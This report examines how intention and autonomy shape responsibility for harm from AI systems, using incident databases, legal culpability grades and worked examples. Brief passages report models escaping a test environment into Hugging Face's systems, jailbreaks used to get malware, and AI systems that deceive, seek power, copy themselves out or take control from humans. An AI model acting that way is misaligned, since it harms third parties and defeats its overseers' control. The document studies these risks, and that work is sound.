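# Intentional and unintentional harm from AI systems, and how autonomy shifts responsibility

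## What harm, intention and autonomy mean here

AI harm is injury, loss or other damage that follows from the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers and lawyers ask of any case whether somebody intended the harm and how much of the decision people left to the system. Who should be held responsible depends on both answers, which vary independently. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money intends harm and makes most of the decisions himself. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian it failed to recognise, nobody intended the collision and there may have been no person driving.

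The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue, recorded more than 1,200 harms and near misses between November 2020 and October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Its entries come from journalism, so it over-represents incidents that journalists find striking, and its totals are a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is.

### Harm, incidents and the chain between system and injury

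*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI harm by four elements: an entity, a harm that the entity suffers or could well suffer, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity may be a person, a company, a building or the natural environment. Tangible harm is harm that a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological injury, is harder to agree on. In October 2020, for example, an automated camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed the play. Hoffmann and Frase point out that some people would call this a disappointment, while others would count the fans' or the referee's distress as harm.

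Hoffmann calls the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the injury the *chain of harm*. The system is directly linked to the harm if the harm would not have occurred had the system not been involved or had it behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase therefore exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash. They include the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late. CSET also gives the example of a child who picks up a phone with a built-in AI assistant and dials an expensive number at random, which it excludes.

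"Direct" is a slightly misleading word here, because another person's decision may come between the AI and the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when companies must report serious incidents, uses nearly the same counterfactual test. In one of its examples, a program misreads a medical scan, a physician relies on the reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The Commission calls this *indirect* causation and counts it. Hoffmann and Frase would count it too, since they do not require the AI to be the only cause. The draft adds its own limit by covering only systems that people use for their intended purpose or misuse in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes harm due to a user's unexpected errors.

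The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. If harm could plausibly follow but has not, the OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls the event a *hazard*. Hoffmann and Frase add a category between these two, the near miss. Suppose a self-driving car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If it injures someone, that is a harm event. If a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, nobody was in danger, but the car could make the same error again.

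### Developers, deployers, users and the people affected

A *developer* builds the system, a *deployer* puts it into use in a particular setting, a *user* operates it, and an *affected person* bears the consequences. Hoffmann imagines OpenAI building a customer-service chatbot on its GPT-5 model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

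The EU's AI Act divides the roles slightly differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions, which call the first role the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is therefore a deployer. The nurse who operates the software is a user in the everyday sense, but Article 3 doesn't define that role separately. It also doesn't define "affected person", although the amended text in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* includes affected persons located in the Union in the Act's scope. An earlier proposal, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined the term as any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected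 by an AI system". This report uses that definition, extended where necessary to cover organisations.

One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops and deploys ChatGPT. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills in-house. The models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, because it had built the models, was running them and had set their task. Hugging Face was the affected party and held none of those roles in the test.

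### Meaning an outcome, causing it and answering for it

A person intends an outcome when they aim at it, either as a *goal* or as a *means*. A man who burns down a warehouse because he loves fires intends the fire as a goal. An owner who burns it down for the insurance money intends the fire as a means. He may regret the fire and would gladly take the money without it, but his plan needs the building to burn. The working test for a means is whether the plan would fail if the outcome didn't happen. A tenant who burns down the same warehouse by leaving a pan on the stove causes the fire without intending it, because the fire is not part of anything he is trying to do.

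Much real conduct falls between deliberate harm and pure accident. Hoffmann sorts AI harms into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, but concedes that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm in the middle. Placing a case on that spectrum requires knowing what developers and deployers discussed among themselves, which outsiders seldom do. When that evidence is missing, she classes the harm as unintentional. This convention is sensible, but it would also class deliberate harm as unintentional if a company hid its intentions well.

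We also need to separate three kinds of responsibility. People are *causally* responsible for a harm if something they did or failed to do helped bring it about. They are *morally* responsible if it is fair to blame them for it. They are *legally* responsible if the law can punish them for it or make them pay. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without deserving any blame. The tenant with the pan is causally responsible, whether or not the tenant is also morally or legally responsible.

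### Automation, autonomy and capability

*Automation* means giving a machine a task that a person would otherwise do. *Autonomy* is how much of the deciding and acting the machine does without a human. *Capability* is how well it can do the task. An irrigation timer that waters a field all summer with nobody present has a good deal of autonomy but almost no capability.

Capability and autonomy are also separate in *AI agents*, systems built on a language model that plan and carry out many steps with software tools toward a goal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a decision for developers, who can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before each action, giving it little autonomy, or let a modest agent run unattended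 on a simple, well-defined job. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little in the world, but it may process sums all day without supervision.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside ExxonMobil, reach a similar position in *Separating Capability from Permission* by comparing AI systems with employees. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. They argue that capability limits how much autonomy an organisation can sensibly grant, but does not determine how much it should grant.

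Some researchers don't separate autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with greater capabilities. It also notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. There are several competing numbered scales, as well as an older, coarser vocabulary from the debate over weapons.

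Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by what the human does. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both without any human input. The same terms can describe a loan program or a coding agent, depending on whether a person must approve each action, may stop an action, or does neither. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as out of the loop if supervision is so limited that the operator cannot really intervene. It cites a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supports such weapons but thinks oversight is worthless if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

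People move between these positions as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers use Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Newer users switched approval off in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often with experience, rising from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

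The study also bears on whether autonomy simply follows capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if capability alone were responsible. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers one company's product in a single trade, and the product and its customers were changing at the same time. Still, it fits Feng and colleagues' view better than the view that autonomy simply follows capability.

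### One overdose, four versions

Suppose a hospital program calculates morphine doses at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A patient who weighs 60 kilograms should get 6 milligrams, but he gets 13.2 and his breathing fails. The program used 132 kilograms as his weight. An employee who wanted to kill him may have typed 132 into his record, or faulty code may have converted his weight to about 132 pounds and then treated the pounds as kilograms. In either case, the program may display the dose on a screen for a nurse to give, or it may control a pump that delivers the drug without human approval.

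In the case where the program advises and the employee kills, only the employee intended the harm. The nurse caused it by giving the injection, but she neither wanted it nor needed it to achieve anything else. She could also have stopped it, because she could see that the man did not weigh 132 kilograms. Anyone who knew the facts would question the employee first and treat the nurse as a witness. The program contributed little, because it calculated correctly from a false weight, and a nurse with a pocket calculator and the same record would also have reached 13.2. By Hoffmann and Frase's test, this killing may therefore not be an AI harm at all.

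Suppose the program still only advises, but the fault is now in its code and nobody meant any harm. The nurse could still have prevented the harm at the bedside, and so could a tester at the developer or the pharmacist who accepted the software for the hospital, months earlier. The nurse would be questioned first because she made the final decision, and her account of what was on the screen would lead to the developer. The case has the same structure as the Commission's example of a misread scan. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a flaw in an advisory system causes harm by worsening a human decision, whereas a flaw in a system that acts results in an unwanted action.

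With the pump, the malicious employee no longer has to get a false figure past a nurse. The employee's intention and guilt are the same as before. But nobody approves the dose, so the only people who could have prevented it are those who decided beforehand which staff may edit a patient's weight and those who could have set a maximum above which the pump will not run. One would still question the employee first, but then the hospital's managers, because no nurse was in a position to refuse.

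In the last version, the pump runs on the faulty code. No one meant the harm, and no one present could have prevented it. The developer has to explain the conversion first, and then the hospital has to explain why it let a pump act on a figure that nobody reviewed. Zheng and colleagues would question the hospital about reversibility in particular. They observe that a programmer can undo an agent's change to a code repository, but nobody can take back a control command to a chemical plant. Giving morphine is closer to the plant command, because an antidote helps only if somebody notices the overdose in time.

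An investigator arriving on the ward would not know which of the four versions had happened, because the patient's condition and the figure of 13.2 milligrams are the same in all of them. The pump or the syringe would show who gave the drug, but the investigator could distinguish sabotage from a bug only by checking the record's edit history. If the hospital keeps no such history, this is another case that Hoffmann has to classify by assumption.

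As a middle option, the hospital might let the pump run by itself while a nurse at a central desk can halt it, which puts her "on the loop". If she has thirty pumps to watch and her alarm sounds only after the drug has gone in, Human Rights Watch's qualification applies, and the first people to question are those who designed her job.

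## Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers commonly divide AI risk into *misuse*, in which a person uses a system to cause harm against its developer's intentions, and *accidents*, in which nobody involved intends the harm. Some add *structural risk*, which comes mainly from incentives and competition among many actors. The faulty conversion in the hospital example was an accident, but many real cases are harder to classify.

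### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

Hoffmann identified her six mechanisms by looking for recurring patterns in how AI systems led to injury across more than 200 incidents. The three intentional mechanisms differ in who intends the harm.

In *harm by design*, the developer intends the harm, and usually the user does too, so the system can do harm without malfunctioning. Hoffmann's examples include military targeting systems, whose harm may be lawful, and "nudify" apps, which people use to make sexual images of others without their consent, overwhelmingly of women and girls. She also includes the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, which are accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products.

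In *misuse*, only the user intends the harm. In 2023, people on the forum 4chan used a voice synthesiser from ElevenLabs to make hateful and violent recordings in the voices of celebrities. Much simpler systems can also be misused. Antisemitic groups tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the phrase "Jewish baby stroller". Because no such product exists, Google's image search had only these pictures to show people who searched for the phrase. The algorithm was matching words to pictures, as its developers intended.

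In an *attack*, an outsider interferes with the system itself. For example, researchers have shown that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. That was an experiment, as are most of the attacks in the AI Incident Database. Real attackers more often use "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to break its developer's rules. They do this so they can misuse the model, for example to produce malware or phishing emails.

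*AI failure*, the first of the unintentional mechanisms, covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

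*Failure of human oversight* means that a person who should have caught the system's mistake let it through. In one case, a voice-recognition program flagged large numbers of people for cheating in an English test, reviewers upheld the findings, and Britain cancelled thousands of visas.

*Integration harm* is damage that a working system causes in the setting where it is used, without anyone misusing or attacking it. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number. Officers busy with these alerts were slower to reach 911 callers and less likely to make an arrest when they got there.

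### What the incident counts can support

Hoffmann had not chosen her original incidents at random, so she checked the scheme on a new random sample of 200. AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 incidents. In 48 others, nearly a quarter of the sample, she could not tell harm by design from misuse. An outsider who sees a fake video usually can't tell whether its maker misused a general-purpose tool or used one built to make fakes. An incident can involve several of the six mechanisms, so their counts don't add up to 200.

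Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*, which covers the whole database, puts the intentional share at about half. The difference may be partly due to timing. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reports. Hoffmann also treats doubtful cases as unintentional, which lowers her count of intentional incidents. The MIT project uses a language model to classify the reports. Its developers say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they warn that some of its classifications will be wrong.

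Because the database favours striking stories, we can't infer from either figure what share of all AI harm is intentional. The slow police response in Chicago became visible only when somebody analysed years of data. Hoffmann therefore suspects that integration harm is more common than it appears from the database. Some harms never enter the database. If students learn less because they rely on chatbots, for example, there is no single event to report.

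Press reports also leave out the details that would reveal intention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting is inadequate for incidents involving agents, and gives users' prompts as an example of the information investigators need. A prompt would often show whether the user asked for the harm, and so whether to call the case misuse or failure.

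### The MIT causal scheme

The MIT incident tracker takes its categories from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a larger project that collected 1,725 predicted or described risks from 74 existing frameworks. The researchers were able to classify 1,480 of these risks by *entity* (who or what causes the risk), *intent* (whether it is intentional) and *time* (when it arises relative to the system's deployment).

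| Factor | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: 38% | AI: 42% | Interaction of the two, or unclear: 20% |
| Intent | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | Unclear: 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | Both, or unclear: 25% |

These percentages are shares of what authors have written about, not measures of how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. Intent was unclear for 30% of the risks. In some cases the original author named a danger, such as privacy problems with the external tools that language models use, without explaining how it would come about. In others the harm could be intentional or unintentional. A system might invade people's privacy because its owner wants their data or because nobody thought about what it was collecting. Slattery and colleagues followed each author's wording and did not guess. One person coded each risk, and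 the team has not yet tested whether outsiders using the scheme would reach the same answers.

The MIT definition of "intentional" is also broader than the ordinary one. It covers any *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone aimed at it. Suppose an owner burns down his warehouse for the insurance money, knowing that the smoke will ruin the stock of the shop next door. Under the MIT definition, that damage is intentional because he expects it, even though he doesn't want it and his plan doesn't need it.

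The scheme allows a risk to be classified as both caused by an AI and intentional. About 8% of the classified risks are in this category, with 5% arising after deployment and 3% having no single clear timing. They include systems that deceive people or seek power in pursuit of their own goals. Hoffmann has no such category because she attributes each of her intentional mechanisms to a human, and she would probably have to classify a system that deceived its own developer under AI failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, covers such cases under *misalignment*, where the system does something that it knows its developer didn't intend. Under *mistakes*, the system causes harm without realising it. Like the first scheme, the paper describes AI systems as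 if they had intentions, without trying to prove that they can have them.

### The case for a structural category

The DeepMind paper's remaining categories are misuse and structural risk. The structural risk category draws heavily on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They object that "misuse" and "accident" both direct attention to the final step before the harm, where a person abused the system or the system misbehaved. Policymakers then try to deter that person or to make engineers more careful. But in many situations, they argue, the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

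The railways before the First World War are a historical example of structural risk. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

AI could make war more likely by changing the strategic situation, even if no AI were used in the fighting. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to strike back. If a rival could use AI to find its hidden missiles and submarines, the state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis.

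Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the 2018 Uber crash. Investigators found that the car, despite its poor vision, had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More and better engineers might have helped, as might regulation or liability rules that changed the engineers' incentives. Countries competing over weapons have no shared authority to impose such rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would choose autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage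 in speed.

A perception problem, a bad engineering decision and commercial pressure all contributed to the Uber crash, so it doesn't belong in just one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a given risk would fall if incentives changed. The essay does describe some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one, well-meaning companies and governments hand more and more control to AI systems because anyone who holds back will lose to competitors, and eventually humans no longer determine what happens.

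### Krueger's objection and the replies

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wanted researchers to stop using the two terms as a pair unless they added caveats. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, most of which he considers structural. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. He instead expects developers to know about a danger and go ahead because they are "somewhat selfish" and stand to gain a great deal. The two labels obscure this recklessness and negligence, as well as the competition that encourages them.

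Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving term. He said people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault in particular. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger and noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it seems to excuse drivers.

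Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers would then ask themselves whether they felt reckless, find that they didn't, and conclude that the risk was low. People evidently understand "accident" in different ways. Defining it as harm that nobody involved intended avoids the problem, provided that one asks separately whether anybody was at fault.

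Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone because its operators want it to from one that does so against their wishes. He said newcomers tend to assume he means the first, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. But he agreed that misuse and accident don't cover everything. For example, if two countries at war both used AI and humanity died in the crossfire, each system might have done what its designers asked. Bensinger considered a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power and loses control of it. He would call the resulting disaster an accident despite the builder's malice, because the builder's wishes no longer affect the outcome.

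The best argument for keeping the categories is that different kinds of harm need different remedies. A commenter called zeshen compared AI with guns. Safety procedures help when an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, laws and security help against school shootings, and diplomacy helps against war. Krueger conceded that the distinction might be useful in "very limited contexts" but thought AI too unlike guns for the comparison to work.

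Hoffmann's incidents support zeshen's point directly. A safeguard in ElevenLabs' software could hinder the 4chan users, but it would not stop a developer from selling a nudify app. Neither filters nor prosecutions would have corrected the care algorithm in Arkansas. The DeepMind paper likewise separates misuse from misalignment because defences against a hostile user differ from those against a hostile AI. It adds that one incident may need both kinds of defence, for example if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

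Measures against one category of risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably does what its users want will also do so for malicious users. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

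Other schemes address Krueger's complaint more directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which surveys rival classifications, describes one based on accountability that has separate categories for "willful indifference" and "diffusion of responsibility". A developer who ignored a known danger would fit under "willful indifference" without being classed as either malicious or unlucky.

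### The Starbucks scheduling program

Starbucks used software from Kronos to predict sales and work out which of its 130,000 baristas each café needed, and when. The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) followed Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego. She rarely knew her hours more than three days before the working week began. One July weekend she was due to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, then start at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. She had put her degree on hold because she couldn't commit to classes, and had moved out of her aunt's home partly because of friction over the schedule.

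The Kronos scheduling program did what Starbucks bought it to do, but classifications of the resulting harm differ. Hoffmann classifies it as an integration harm, and therefore unintentional, because Starbucks overlooked its employees' needs but is unlikely to have wanted to cause hardship. The AI Incident Database's page *Kronos Scheduling Algorithm Allegedly Caused Financial Issues for Starbucks Employees* includes two other classifications. An early CSET classification lists the intent as "Unclear", while a machine classification under the MIT scheme lists it as "Intentional" and the AI as the cause.

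Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Starbucks planned to save money by using irregular hours to match staff to customers. Navarro's troubles with childcare did not contribute to those savings, which would have been just as large if she had had free childcare day and night. In the ordinary sense, then, Starbucks intended the irregular hours but not the hardship. The MIT definition requires only that the hardship was an expected outcome. Anyone who had considered how a single parent would manage on three days' notice would have expected it, but the public evidence doesn't show whether anyone at Starbucks had considered this before 2014.

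Naming the AI as the cause is harder to defend. The program picked the shifts, but Starbucks decided what it should optimise and what it could leave out. A barista in Atlanta complained in 2015 that managers blamed the software when employees raised problems with their hours. Anyone who classifies the AI as the cause is in effect accepting that excuse.

After the 2014 article, Starbucks promised more consistent schedules, yet CBS News' *Is Starbucks shortchanging its baristas?* (2015) found a barista in Georgia whose hours were still wildly inconsistent. The harm to employees was much the same as before, but it was no longer unforeseen, because the company now knew about the problem. The Seattle Times' *Starbucks says its scheduling practices have improved* (2016) reported that managers now had to post schedules 14 days ahead, up from 10, and that the software blocked shifts less than eight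 hours apart. That rule would have prevented Navarro's five-hour gap between Friday and Saturday. But one barista had heard from colleagues at other stores who still got three or four days' notice.

The case also has a structural side. According to the New York Times, virtually every major retail and restaurant chain used scheduling software, and managers' pay often depended on how efficiently they staffed their stores. One considerate manager could not have changed much, but Starbucks as a whole could, and its new rules are evidence that competition had not left it without a choice. Other employers were slower. The Aspen Institute (2023) cites a finding that 64% of service workers had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules in the autumn of 2021. Seattle, New York, Chicago, Oregon and several other places have passed laws that require more predictable hours. These laws bind all the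 local competitors they cover at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend this kind of remedy, which a search for a culprit or a bug would be unlikely to produce.

OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) describes Yves Valerus, a telephone interpreter for LanguageLine who had a regular full-time schedule until 2025. Her employer then suffered a downturn and introduced new scheduling software. Her hours became fewer and less predictable, and by the end of the year her pay had fallen by almost 20%. Weaker demand would probably have reduced interpreters' work under any system, so her pay cut alone does not measure the harm the software did.

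## Harm that was foreseen but not intended

Many AI harms, like the hardship Starbucks's schedules caused, fall between malice and pure accident. To judge these cases, we need to know what the people involved expected and what they could have done instead.

### Four grades of fault

American criminal statutes used to rely on words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, offers four ranked mental states instead, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. The Code is not itself law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) finds its influence in the culpability provisions of twenty-five states, and New Hampshire's criminal code uses all four terms (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

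UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* page gives the definitions. A person causes a result

- *purposely* if causing it is their conscious object;
- *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it;
- *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
- *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk but are not.

The last two grades also require the lapse to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Civil courts use "negligence" more broadly, for any failure to take reasonable care. Criminal law usually requires a gross failure because its penalties are heavier, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019).

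Suppose a company sells an AI dispatcher that sets delivery deadlines for scooter couriers. A new "rush" feature shortens the deadlines, and a rider who speeds to meet one crashes and breaks his leg. The company's fault could fall into any of the four grades, even if the software and the crash were the same in each case.

Suppose the company also runs its own delivery service, and it shortens the deadlines of a rival's riders so that they end up in hospital and leave the rival short-handed. The company injures the riders on purpose because its plan depends on their injuries, even if it takes no pleasure in them.

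In a version of the case without the rivalry, the company only wants faster deliveries, but it has already tried the feature in another city, where riders crashed every week. Riders are practically certain to crash here too, so the company injures them knowingly. If there was no earlier trial, but an engineer warned of a 30% chance of a serious crash in the first month and a manager released the feature anyway, the company is reckless. If nobody at the company asked whether riders could meet the deadlines without speeding, the company is negligent, provided that failing to ask was a gross lapse for a maker of dispatch software.

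Harm can also occur without fault. If the rider had kept to the speed limit and crashed because of a hidden brake defect, no amount of care over deadlines would have helped him.

The higher grades include the lower ones, so a prosecutor who needs to show only negligence can do so by proving purpose. If a statute doesn't name a grade, the Code requires at least recklessness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that recklessness is often the minimum for a crime, while civil courts deal with most negligence. Whether the manager is prosecuted or only sued may therefore depend on whether he read the engineer's warning.

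The manager might have read it and persuaded himself that the riders would slow down. Some legal systems call it "conscious negligence" when a person foresees harm but trusts that it won't happen. The Model Penal Code has no such grade. Under the Code, a manager who still recognised a substantial risk was reckless, and one who had sincerely persuaded himself that there was no such risk was at most negligent. This is uncomfortable because it favours people who are good at deceiving themselves.

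When a product has many users, recklessness is harder to distinguish from knowledge. If each rider independently has a 1% chance of a serious crash, a company with one rider takes a small risk, but with a thousand riders the chance of at least one crash is over 99.9%. Whether the company *knowingly* injures someone then depends on whether "the result" means an injury to a particular rider or to any rider, and the Code's definition doesn't settle this. On the second reading, every large carmaker knowingly kills people. Carmakers could hardly deny knowing about the risk, so they would have to argue that it is justified. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives ordinary driving as an example of a risk to others that people consider reasonable.

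### Double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In the standard modern example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a second bombs a military target, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians. Many people think only the second pilot's raid can be permissible.

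In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, an act with a good and a bad effect must meet four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people must also try to minimise the side effect, even if this means accepting more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit.

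The doctrine therefore does not excuse all side effects. The dispatch company that knowingly injures riders does not use their injuries as a means, but it fails the fourth condition because faster lunch deliveries are too small a benefit to justify the injuries, and it fails Walzer's test because it could have capped the deadlines. The doctrine makes a difference only where the benefit is large. If the couriers carried blood to hospitals and short deadlines saved many lives, the company might be justified in accepting some crashes that it couldn't prevent. The strict version of the doctrine would still forbid the company from deliberately injuring riders, even to save as many lives.

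The main objection is that a person's intentions do not affect whether an act is permissible. Suppose two companies offer the same blood-delivery service, with the same software and the same expected numbers of lives saved and riders hurt. One company's founder regrets the crashes, and the other's secretly wants them because they will weaken a competitor. A city deciding whether to allow the service would want to know about the lives saved, the crashes and the alternatives, but it would be strange if it also had to find out what each founder privately hoped for. T. M. Scanlon concludes that an intention to harm shows what is wrong with someone's reasoning, but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

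A defender of the doctrine can reply that intentions guide what people do next. On one reading, Aquinas worried that a man who aims to kill his attacker will use more violence than one who aims only to survive. Similarly, the founder who regrets the crashes will welcome a device that prevents them, while the one who wants them will look for a way around it. This is a good reason for a regulator to care about intentions, but it doesn't fully answer Scanlon, because the founders differ in what they do later, and the city could judge those later acts separately.

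It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. The company that wants to leave its rival short-handed could argue that it needed the riders only to be absent from work, and that their broken legs were a side effect. Most people would reject this argument, but philosophers have not agreed on a principle that explains why. They call this difficulty the *problem of closeness*.

Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Anyone who codes AI incidents as "intentional" or "unintentional" could make the same error, particularly when the incident involves an unpopular company.

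### The degree of blameworthiness

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a measure of blame that doesn't depend on whether the harm was intended, and they define intention separately. The measure compares what someone did with what they could have done instead, given what they believed at the time.

It starts from a *causal model*, a set of variables and equations that describe how some variables determine others. One variable is the person's action. Others represent background conditions that the person doesn't control. A *context* is a full set of values for these conditions.

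For the dispatcher, the action is releasing the rush feature with or without a cap that rejects any deadline a rider could meet only by speeding. The outcome is whether a rider has a serious crash in the first month. There are three possible contexts. In a quiet month, nobody crashes either way. In a busy month, somebody crashes only if there is no cap. In an unlucky month, somebody crashes with or without the cap.

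The company doesn't know which kind of month it will get. Its *epistemic state* consists of the models and contexts it considers possible, a probability for each, and a measure of how much it values each possible outcome. Suppose it gives a quiet month a probability of 0.70, a busy month 0.20 and an unlucky month 0.10. The chance of a crash is then 0.30 without the cap (0.20 + 0.10) and 0.10 with it.

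The first quantity to calculate, delta (δ), is how much more likely the harm is under the chosen act than under an alternative. Here δ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the alternative is no safer than the chosen act, δ is zero, because nobody can blame the company for rejecting an option that wouldn't have helped.

Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but few people would blame Bob. The measure therefore reduces δ according to the alternative's extra cost:

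**blame = δ × (N − extra cost) ÷ N**

Whoever makes the judgement chooses the number N, which must be greater than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the extra cost of the alternative reduces blame. If the alternative costs no more than the chosen act, blame is not reduced.

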